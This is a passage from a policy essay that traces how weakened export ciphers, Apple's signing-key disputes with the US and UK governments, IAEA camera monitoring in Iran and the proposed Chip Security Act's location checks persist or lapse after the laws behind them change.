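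The same researchers published the first public analysis of the cipher in 2021, 23 years after its design. They showed that an attacker could break it with about as much work as trying every 40-bit key, using 44.5 gigabytes of memory and a very short stretch of known data. The weakness came from an interaction between the cipher's internal registers and the way it loads the key into them. The team judged that the designers must have intended this interaction because it was so unlikely to arise by chance. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, more cautiously describe the weakness as "presumably hidden intentionally".

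GEA-1's strength matches the 40-bit limit in US export rules. Those rules did not directly govern a European standards body, but export restrictions of the period are the most plausible reason for the cipher's strength. The researchers found no similar sign that its successor, GEA-2, was deliberately weakened. They could break GEA-2 too, but doing so took more work and much more known data.

Because the weakness is part of the cipher itself, a phone company can avoid it only by not using GEA-1, and no public analysis showed why it should until 2021. Phones still fall back on 2G where they cannot find a newer network, and some payment terminals depend on it. Whether such a device ever uses GEA-1 depends on which ciphers it and the network both support. The same kind of negotiation kept the export methods available on the web.

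### Why nobody removed the options

Compatibility was the usual reason for keeping the weak methods. A company that removed them risked cutting off customers with old software, and could not easily tell how many such customers it had. Mail administrators had a better argument, that bad encryption was better than none, because many mail servers send a message unencrypted if they share no encryption method with the receiving server. In the DROWN scans, 28% of servers on the main port for delivering mail still accepted SSLv2.

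Nobody was responsible for removing the methods, either. The export bureau controlled what companies sold abroad and had no obvious power over the settings of a domestic web server. The TLS standard could deprecate a method but could not delete it from anyone's product. Library developers kept the code in case their users needed it, and many of those users accepted whatever the library offered. The letters that companies sent to the bureau after January 2000 were perhaps the best opportunity to get the methods removed, since each letter was about the key lengths in a particular product. The bureau could have asked companies what they would do with the short keys, but it was concerned with whether a product was safe to export, and a leftover weak option did not make exporting it less safe.

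The weak methods caused no visible trouble, and administrators considered them harmless because modern browsers never requested them. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had made a similar assumption about the old SSLv2 protocol. They described attacks on it in 1996 and expected their findings to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. Twenty years later, about six million HTTPS servers still accepted SSLv2.

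Working attacks changed this, published with what they cost to run and how many servers were at risk. Aviram and colleagues observe that software makers will give up compatibility only when an attack is practical. A few of those makers could then protect most users. Updates to the main browsers fixed the FREAK bug. After Logjam, Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome began raising their minimum length for Diffie-Hellman primes to 1024 bits, and Akamai, which delivers web content for many large companies, removed all support for export encryption from its servers.

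Browser updates could not stop DROWN because the attack exploited a weakness in servers, so the servers had to change. OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to configure a server to be vulnerable, and Microsoft had already disabled SSLv2 in every supported version of its server software. These changes reached only servers whose owners installed them, and Aviram and colleagues expected some servers to remain vulnerable for years.

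## Apple's signing key and governments that had no specific law: 2016 to 2026

In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone. No statute specifically authorized such an order, so the government relied on a general law from 1789. Apple refused, and the FBI got into the phone another way before a higher court could rule. The United Kingdom has a specific statute, which its government has used to demand that Apple remain able to read data its customers store online.

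Apple's signing key gave it the same kind of power over its devices that an AI chip designer would keep after a licensing law expired, although neither dispute began with a lapsed law.

### The software the FBI wanted

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Investigators later seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C owned by the county, whose health department employed him. They had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but nobody could supply the passcode.

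An iPhone encrypts its contents with keys that depend on both the passcode and a secret number built into the processor. The FBI had no way to read that number out of the phone, so it could not copy the data to a faster computer and guess the passcode there. It had to guess on the phone itself, where Apple's operating system, iOS, accepted passcodes only through the touchscreen and imposed growing delays after repeated mistakes. iOS could also erase the phone's data after ten wrong guesses, according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of US cases.

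These limits were in the software, so different software could remove them. But the phone checked for Apple's signature before running an operating system, so it would have rejected one the FBI had written. In the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* supporting their request for an order, US Department of Justice prosecutors told the court that Apple had "the exclusive technical means" to help.

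Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the request on 16 February 2016, the day the government made it, without first hearing from Apple. *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) required Apple to disable the erase function and let the FBI submit passcodes electronically. Apple also had to remove any delay between guesses that the hardware did not cause. According to Apple's published figures, the hardware took about 80 milliseconds per guess. At that speed, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes, or all one million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours.

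The order suggested that Apple write and sign a software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run on no other phone. The file would run from temporary memory and leave iOS and the user's data unchanged. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI guess passcodes remotely. It could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable.

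The restriction to one phone would probably have worked, since altering the identifier would have invalidated Apple's signature. But Apple could have signed another copy for another phone, so the number of phones affected would have depended on how many more orders the courts granted.

### The All Writs Act dispute

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" and consistent with established legal principles. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavily the order would burden it and whether the FBI needed its help. Prosecutors argued that Apple met this test because it had made the phone, controlled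 what software could run on it and wrote software as its ordinary business.

Apple announced that it would fight the order. On 19 February, the US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California responded with the *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), which gave a hearing date of 22 March.

Apple's main argument was that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power and had withheld it. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. But the Act does not authorise police to require a specific design for equipment, services or features, and it exempts "information services", a category to which Apple said it belonged. Even telephone companies do not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless they supplied the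 encryption and have the information to undo it.

The government replied that CALEA concerns wiretaps on networks, whereas investigators already had this phone and a warrant to search it. CALEA's wording gives that reply some support, because the limit on design mandates defines what CALEA itself authorises and doesn't expressly stop a court from using another law. Apple therefore needed the court to infer from CALEA and from later debates in Washington that Congress had decided against such orders.

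Apple also argued that the burden was unreasonable. Erik Neuenschwander, its manager of user privacy, estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to create the software. Prosecutors pointed out in the US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that this could mean as few as six of Apple's 100,000 employees for as little as two weeks. The work was small for a company of Apple's size. Apple's better argument was that if courts granted more orders in later cases, it would have to guard the software permanently or rebuild it each time. It also argued that compelling it to write code violated its freedom of speech.

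In a footnote to their reply, prosecutors said they had not demanded the signing key itself because they expected Apple to find that less acceptable. They offered to take the key and the iOS source code instead if Apple preferred to spare its programmers the work. With the key, the FBI could have signed software for other iPhones too, so the restriction to one phone would have depended on the FBI's restraint.

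### Two rulings and no appeal

A federal court in Brooklyn was already considering a similar request. The government applied on 8 October 2015 and the court issued its main ruling on 29 February 2016, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. The phone belonged to a defendant in a drug case. It ran an older version of iOS, from which Apple could extract some data without writing a new operating system, so the government was asking Apple to do less than in the California case.

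Magistrate Judge James Orenstein still refused to issue the order. He held that an order is not consistent with established legal principles if Congress has considered granting the authority for it and chosen not to. He reasoned that the government's reading would let a court give investigators almost any power that Congress had not expressly prohibited. He would also have refused under the Supreme Court's 1977 test, because Apple had too little connection to the crime, the burden was unreasonable, and the government had not proved that it needed Apple's help.

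Orenstein's ruling deserves more weight than Pym's order because he heard both sides and gave detailed reasons. But a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The government asked a district judge to grant the order after all, then dropped the request in April when someone supplied the passcode.

The California case ended in a similar way. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, prosecutors asked to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later, less than six weeks after claiming that only Apple could help, they reported that the FBI had obtained the data and no longer needed Apple, and Pym withdrew her order.

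The Justice Department's inspector general examined that claim in a March 2018 report. It cleared FBI officials of giving Congress false testimony about their capabilities, but criticised poor communication between the bureau's technical units. One unit chief began asking outside companies about the phone only shortly before the government applied for the order, and one of them was already about 90% of the way to a working method. Another unit chief was unhappy that the company's success had ended the case against Apple. These findings matter legally because the government had to show that it needed Apple's help.

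No US appellate court decided whether the All Writs Act can force a company to sign software. The two cases show that a company with a signing key can face such demands under general law, whether or not a court ultimately upholds them.

If a US licensing law for AI chips expired and the government asked a court to make a chip designer keep enforcing the old limits, the designer would have a weaker argument than Apple about the burden. The licence check would already exist, and the designer might only need to sign a file. Its argument about Congress would probably be stronger than Apple's, because Congress would have granted a specific power and then let it end. The All Writs Act also only supports proceedings over which a court already has authority, such as those under a search warrant, so the government would have a better chance of using it against particular chips than of reviving a whole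 licensing scheme.

### What British law allows

Britain's Parliament has legislated on the question that Congress left open. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, which obliges the company to be able to assist when officials later serve a warrant. The company's duties can include removing encryption it has itself applied. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve it. The Home Secretary can also give a notice to a company outside the UK and require it to act there.

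A notice does not itself authorise anyone to read a customer's data. According to the Home Office code of practice, a company may have to "maintain the capability to remove encryption" and use it when it receives a warrant or similar authorisation. The duty applies only where compliance is reasonably practicable, and it does not cover encryption that somebody else applied.

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Home Secretary to consult the company before giving it a notice, and to consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users. The company must then comply, and must not reveal that the notice exists without permission. It can ask for a review and need not comply with the disputed parts in the meantime. During the review, the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* prohibits it from making changes that would reduce its ability to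 assist. For instance, it could not move the affected service to encryption for which it held no key. The code permits routine security patches.

In the San Bernardino case, the US government wanted Apple to use an ability it already had. A British notice can also prevent a company from giving up such an ability, or require it to develop one.

### The notice to Apple

The British dispute concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple encrypts customers' data but keeps the keys in its data centres, so it can decrypt the data when it receives a warrant. Customers can turn on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys for backups, photos and most other data only on their own devices. Apple then cannot read that data, but it still holds the keys for email, contacts and calendars.

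The Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and the *Washington Post* revealed it on 7 February. A court filing in August used "assumed facts" to describe the notice's scope, which let a tribunal hear legal arguments without the government confirming anything. On those facts, the notice covered the iCloud data of customers anywhere in the world, including data outside Advanced Data Protection.

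Apple probably had a technical way to comply, because it signs the software on its customers' devices and could in principle have sent them an update that copied their keys to its servers. Instead, it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Apple says on its UK support page that it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

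Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggested that Apple had effectively complied by withdrawing the option. That is plausible for new British customers, whose keys Apple now keeps, but not if the notice applies worldwide, because customers elsewhere can still turn the option on. Even in Britain, existing users must turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, and by 21 November 2026 Apple had not set them a deadline.

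The US government objected to the notice. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The *Financial Times* reported on 1 October that Britain had issued a new order in September. It reportedly applied only to British users. EFF (2025) argued that this change did not make the demand any better.

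The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, infer that the government either withdrew and reissued the notice or substantially modified it under US pressure.

Throughout this period the British government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. The Home Secretary argued that even confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. The tribunal rejected this argument on 19 November 2026 in a judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had told the tribunal that it had investigated the press reports and found no official source for them. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the government gave no details of that investigation.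 The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some reports, so official confirmation would tell hostile parties little new.

The tribunal accepted that publishing the notice's full contents would damage national security. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not let the government regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. A government spokesperson said after the ruling that Apple had helped the police for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

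### When a notice ends

The 2024 Act made technical capability notices expire after two years unless the Home Secretary renews or extends them. To renew a notice, the Home Secretary must again find it necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must again approve it. A variation that adds duties also needs a commissioner's approval and extends the notice by two years, but one that only removes duties does not extend it. The Home Secretary must also review every notice regularly, but the code lets her decide when to do so.

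*The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1 and Transitional Provisions)* (2024) gave older notices a new two-year period starting on 14 October 2024. Any that the government had not renewed, extended or revoked therefore lapsed in mid-October 2026. Companies must keep notices secret, so the public cannot tell how many there were or which ended.

The expiry date of Apple's notice depends on whether the government issued a new notice in September 2025 or narrowed the one from January. A new notice would last until September 2027. The January notice, if only narrowed, would reach the end of its original two years in January 2027, probably before the hearing, unless the Home Secretary renews it.

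Expiry would end Apple's duties under the notice, but officials could still serve warrants. According to the code, a warrant can itself require a company to take reasonably practicable steps, including supplying data in readable form. So as long as Apple holds the keys to a British customer's backups, it can receive a warrant for those backups whether or not a notice is in force. Apple could give up the keys by offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain again, but only for customers who turned it on, and the Home Secretary could respond with another notice.

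## Nuclear monitoring equipment in Iran after the agreement stopped being applied

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted in a 2015 nuclear agreement. It let cameras belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites, run for another 16 months but kept the recordings. In June 2022 it told the IAEA to remove the cameras. The IAEA has concluded that it can never fully reconstruct what Iran produced in the meantime.

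The IAEA and Iran shared control of the monitoring in Iran, whereas Apple alone could sign software for an iPhone. The IAEA owned the devices, and Iran owned the buildings and, from 2021, held the data.

### What the agreement added to ordinary safeguards

Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, which requires it to report its nuclear material, supply design information about its nuclear facilities and let inspectors check both. The agreement is binding under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and no later deal has replaced it.

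The 2015 agreement, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a separate bargain in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) and asked the IAEA to monitor Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted.

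Ordinary safeguards mostly track nuclear material. The JCPOA also let the IAEA monitor places that contained none, especially the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. The agreement capped that share at 3.67%, far below the about 90% typically needed for a weapon.

The IAEA put cameras in the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, which form the spinning part of a centrifuge, and in the places where Iran stored spare centrifuges. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, an online monitor continuously measured how enriched the uranium gas was. A flow meter recorded production at a plant making heavy water, which is needed in some reactors that can produce plutonium.

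The IAEA also used electronic seals. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container or equipment since an inspector closed it. It can't stop anyone from opening the container or show what the owner is doing elsewhere. According to a 2021 report in the IAEA's series *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the seals sent their status to inspectors within the nuclear sites. Until February 2021 the agency could also collect the measurements and recordings from its other devices.

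The monitoring devices were separate from Iran's machinery, and a workshop can make rotor tubes just as well without a camera. The monitoring was therefore fail-open, meaning that if it stopped, Iran could keep working but the IAEA would no longer know what Iran was making.

### Recording without access

The United States withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018, and a year later Iran gradually began to drop its commitments. In December 2020 Iran passed a law that required a larger nuclear programme and fewer inspections unless the United States lifted all its sanctions, according to Iran Watch's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" under the JCPOA on 23 February.

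Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, went to Tehran and reached a temporary understanding two days before the deadline. The devices would keep running for up to three months while Iran stored the data under seal. The IAEA hoped to recover the data if Iran returned to its commitments. Davenport (2021), of the Arms Control Association, noted that Iran and the new Biden administration were both signalling interest in a return but had not agreed on the steps.

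The published statement had three points and left the details to a technical annex. It did not settle what would happen to the recordings if Iran never returned to the agreement. In the first point, Iran promised to go on applying its safeguards agreement "fully and without limitation", which kept the older treaty out of the dispute.

Iran and the IAEA disagreed about what the safeguards agreement covered. Iran's list of voluntary measures included modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that this rule was part of the safeguards agreement and that Iran could not change it alone, but Iran stopped applying it.

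On 24 May 2021 the two sides extended the understanding by one month. On 17 June Grossi wrote to ask what Iran intended to do when the extension ended. The IAEA reported on 25 June, the day after the extension expired, that Iran had not replied. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Iran's envoy to the agency argued that the understanding existed "to facilitate political negotiations" and not because Iran had any duty to accept it.

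The devices went on recording after the expiry, but the Institute for Science and International Security (2021), a US research group that analyses the IAEA's reports, pointed out that their batteries and memory cards needed replacing at least every three months. A servicing visit due on 24 August did not take place. Iran could therefore end the recording simply by keeping the inspectors out.

### Joint seals and the Karaj workshop

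On 12 September 2021, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the new head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed that inspectors could service "identified equipment" and replace its storage media. Iran would keep the used media under joint seals, which the IAEA explained in a footnote meant one seal from the agency and one from Iran's atomic energy organisation.

With two seals, neither side could open the store without leaving evidence for the other. The seals could not prevent a breach, whereas some proposals for AI chips would block new rules until several states had signed them. Because the store was in Iran, only Iran had the practical opportunity to break in and move or destroy the recordings.

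Inspectors serviced the equipment on 20–22 September, when the memory cards were about to fill up, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment*. The exception was the centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. An unexplained attack in June had damaged the IAEA's equipment there and destroyed some of its data, and Iran had then removed the cameras. When inspectors arrived at the complex on 26 September, Iran refused to let them into the workshop. The IAEA considered this a breach of the agreement made two weeks earlier. Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, answered that the words "identified equipment" had been chosen to exclude Karaj while Iran investigated the attack, according to China Daily (2021).

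The IAEA installed new cameras at Karaj in December, after about six months without a working record there. It could not be certain that Iran had made no parts in that time, and it could no longer recover what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of how much Iran had made and where it had gone. The IAEA still considered the recordings worth keeping because it could check them for inconsistencies with whatever Iran eventually declared.

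### The removal of June 2022

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the cameras and other devices that its safeguards agreement did not require. Western states had just sponsored a resolution criticising Iran at the IAEA's board, and Iran's foreign ministry said the sponsors would be responsible for the consequences, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Between 9 and 11 June inspectors took down 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow meter at the heavy water plant. They stored the equipment at each site under IAEA seals.

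About 40 other cameras stayed because they came under the safeguards agreement, as World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported. Inspectors also kept their regular access to the enrichment plants. They could still check how much enriched uranium Iran had, but not how many centrifuges it was building.

The earlier recordings could still be useful for a short time after the equipment was removed. In a report of 9 June 2022, the IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks and the existing data remained under seal. After that, it would need much more stringent inspections to reach the same confidence. Iran did not allow any of the equipment to be reinstalled in that time.

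### What came back in 2023

Grossi visited Tehran again in March 2023 and agreed on a new joint statement with Iran, which the two sides described differently. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*, Grossi suggested that Iran would let the IAEA reinstall the cameras and online monitor that Iran had disconnected, but the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation suggested that Iran would do nothing contrary to the 2020 law.

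Events were closer to the spokesman's version. On 2 and 3 May, almost eleven months after the removal, inspectors installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows. The IAEA could not see what these cameras recorded (IAEA 2023). The old online monitor stayed in storage.

Iran accepted new enrichment monitors that spring at its underground plant at Fordow and at the pilot plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023) noted that the legal basis for these monitors was the safeguards agreement, not the JCPOA. Grossi said they would alert the IAEA to changes in enrichment in real time. The IAEA thus regained one of the functions it had lost in 2022, with different devices at different plants, because the safeguards agreement also provided a legal basis for it. The IAEA had no second legal basis for monitoring the centrifuge workshops, which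 contained no nuclear material.

### War and the return of UN resolutions

The difference between the two agreements was still visible just before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA's September 2025 report lists when inspectors last verified each JCPOA commitment. They had checked the enrichment equipment at Fordow as recently as 10 June 2025, but had not checked centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021.

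The attacks, which the United States joined, lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the first day and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Satellite images showed that the strikes had destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Centre. Inspectors had left cameras and recordings in storage at the Tehran and Isfahan locations in June 2022, and it is unclear whether these survived.

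On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Cooperation could resume only if Iran's Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met. Unlike the 2020 law, this one also affected inspections under the safeguards agreement. Grossi maintained that Iran could not suspend that agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume.

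On 28 September, six older Security Council resolutions came back into force through a procedure known as snapback. Resolution 2231 had been due to end that October anyway, but some JCPOA commitments were meant to last longer, such as Iran's agreement to enrich uranium only at Natanz for 15 years. Iran called the snapback "null and void". On 20 November, after the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on the restored resolutions, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

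The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment and give the IAEA whatever access it needs to verify this. If they are valid, as the board holds, the agency has a broader mandate than it had under the JCPOA. But it is far less able to carry it out, because the cameras and the monitor are gone and Iran controls inspectors' access. The legal requirement for monitoring has outlasted the monitoring itself, the reverse of what happened with the broadcast flag and the export ciphers.

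Some ordinary inspections resumed for a time. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every declared facility not hit in the 2025 attacks, except a power plant in early construction. Iran did not let them into any of the bombed sites. It wrote that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

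The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. Another strike hit the Karaj workshop, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). By the time the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) appeared in June, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

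The IAEA's latest report, of 13 November 2026, concerns a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the agency about on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the war began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran could have put there. Cameras might have reduced this uncertainty. In the report, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections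 resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

### What the IAEA cannot recover

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge twice, for different reasons. The first loss covers centrifuges and their rotors and bellows, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate (the raw material for enrichment). It began when Iran withheld the recordings in 2021 and became permanent after the monitoring equipment was removed in 2022. The agency reported in 2025 that it will not be able to restore this knowledge.

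According to the IAEA's report of May 2023, inspectors could in principle compare Iran's declarations for February 2021 to June 2022 with the stored recordings, after checking that the recordings were complete and genuine. For the months after June 2022, they would have no recordings to compare. If Iran ever returned to the JCPOA, the IAEA would have to establish a new baseline, a fresh count from which to resume monitoring. It could not rule out that Iran had made many more centrifuges before that count than inspectors had previously seen.

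With a complete camera record, the IAEA could have noticed if parts went missing from the declared workshops. A new count can include only the machines that Iran shows inspectors or that inspectors find. Before the 2025 war, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three known enrichment plants, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many it had elsewhere.

The war caused the second loss of knowledge, which concerns Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, far above the JCPOA's limit and close to weapons grade. The agency cannot now report how much remains or where it is. It treats this loss as urgent but does not describe it as permanent, presumably because inspectors could still find and measure the uranium if Iran let them in.

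### Whether to leave the equipment running

In February 2021, before Iran's halt took effect, Grossi argued for leaving the devices in place, warning that without the JCPOA's monitoring the IAEA might be unable "to recover the knowledge necessary to resume such a verification role in future". On this view, recordings have value even while nobody can see them, because they keep a later return to the agreement possible. The arrangement also didn't require Iran to reveal its secrets immediately, since the data stayed in Iran.

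Eslami said in September 2021 that the cameras had no reason to be there because the other parties had not kept their commitments, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. Gharibabadi objected on legal grounds, arguing that Iran's decisions about the equipment were political and that the IAEA could not treat access to it as a right. When Iran removed the devices in 2022, its officials likewise described the measures it was ending as voluntary goodwill.

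Eslami's complaint has some merit, because the United States had left the agreement and restored its sanctions while Iran was still complying. But it is a better argument for withholding the recordings than for removing the cameras. As long as Iran held the recordings, the cameras gave the other parties no information until Iran chose to return to the agreement. If Iran had not built centrifuges in secret, the cameras would also have helped it prove that.

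Nobody knows how much easier the recordings would have made a return to the JCPOA, because no return took place. The best evidence is the change in the IAEA's estimates. In June 2022, after 16 months without access and the loss of data at Karaj, the agency still thought it could check Iran's declarations if the interruption was short. By May 2023 it thought it would have to establish a new baseline. So keeping the devices running preserved something useful, but only while they ran without a long break.

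Keeping the hardware nearby after it stopped recording made much less difference. Inspectors installed the Esfahan cameras in two days in 2023, but getting Iran's permission had taken almost eleven months, and that permission did not allow them to view the footage.

Split custody also gave Iran leverage. It withheld the footage to press for the revival of the nuclear deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). Each servicing date gave Iran another chance to bargain, because the IAEA would lose data if the visit did not happen. Iran agreed to the September 2021 visit on the eve of an IAEA board meeting, and Western governments then decided not to seek a resolution against it. When they sponsored one the following June, Iran had the cameras removed.

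## The proposed US law on tracking exported AI chips

The Chip Security Act is a bill before the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether anyone has smuggled exported AI chips to countries such as China. Inspections could meet the requirement, as could firmware that verifies roughly where a chip is. Like the IAEA's cameras in Iran, such firmware would report on equipment without stopping it from working. The bill has no end date, and its most recent full text includes no provision for the firmware if Congress later repeals the law.

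### Where the bill stands

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and others. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Its supporters have since tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

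The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The Chip Security Act was one of three bills the negotiators had agreed to include. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, but Faisal expected it within days.

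The most recent full text is therefore *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill dated 28 June that Huizenga drafted as an addition to the defence bill. The negotiators may have changed it since.

### What the bill would require

Under the June text, Commerce would have one year from enactment to make its rule. The rule would cover chips and computers designed or marketed for AI data centres, but not those inside the United States. Any covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would then need a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern. Those destinations include China and every other country under a US arms embargo.

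A mechanism can be separate from the chip. Commerce could accept periodic inspections at the buyer's site, or regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls all of its chips. It could also accept location checks over the internet, or anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that a product has not been diverted. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

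The duty has loosened as the bill has moved through Congress. Cotton's original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification. A discussion draft from August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), allowed a year but still required every mechanism to permit location verification. The committee's text of March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required only verification "to the maximum extent practicable" that a product had not been diverted. The June text is weaker still, requiring verification to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will have sent to Congress.

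The choice of mechanism would largely determine what remains after a repeal. Inspections leave paperwork but nothing on the chip. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so companies could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and it gives Commerce a reason to prefer location checks, which can run every day but leave a working function in the device.

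### How a location check works

The June text describes one option as "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". A landmark server is a computer at a known place. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

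Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and back, a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds can be at most 100 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in Malaysia after 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 km of the server. Even Hainan, China's southernmost large island, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in a Chinese data centre.

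The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow answer is much weaker evidence, because cables rarely run in straight lines and busy networks add delays. The check therefore works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but poorly for finding one that has disappeared. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, or try to extract its secret key and use it in another device near the server. To address chips that stop responding, the June text lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a product is in a permitted place.

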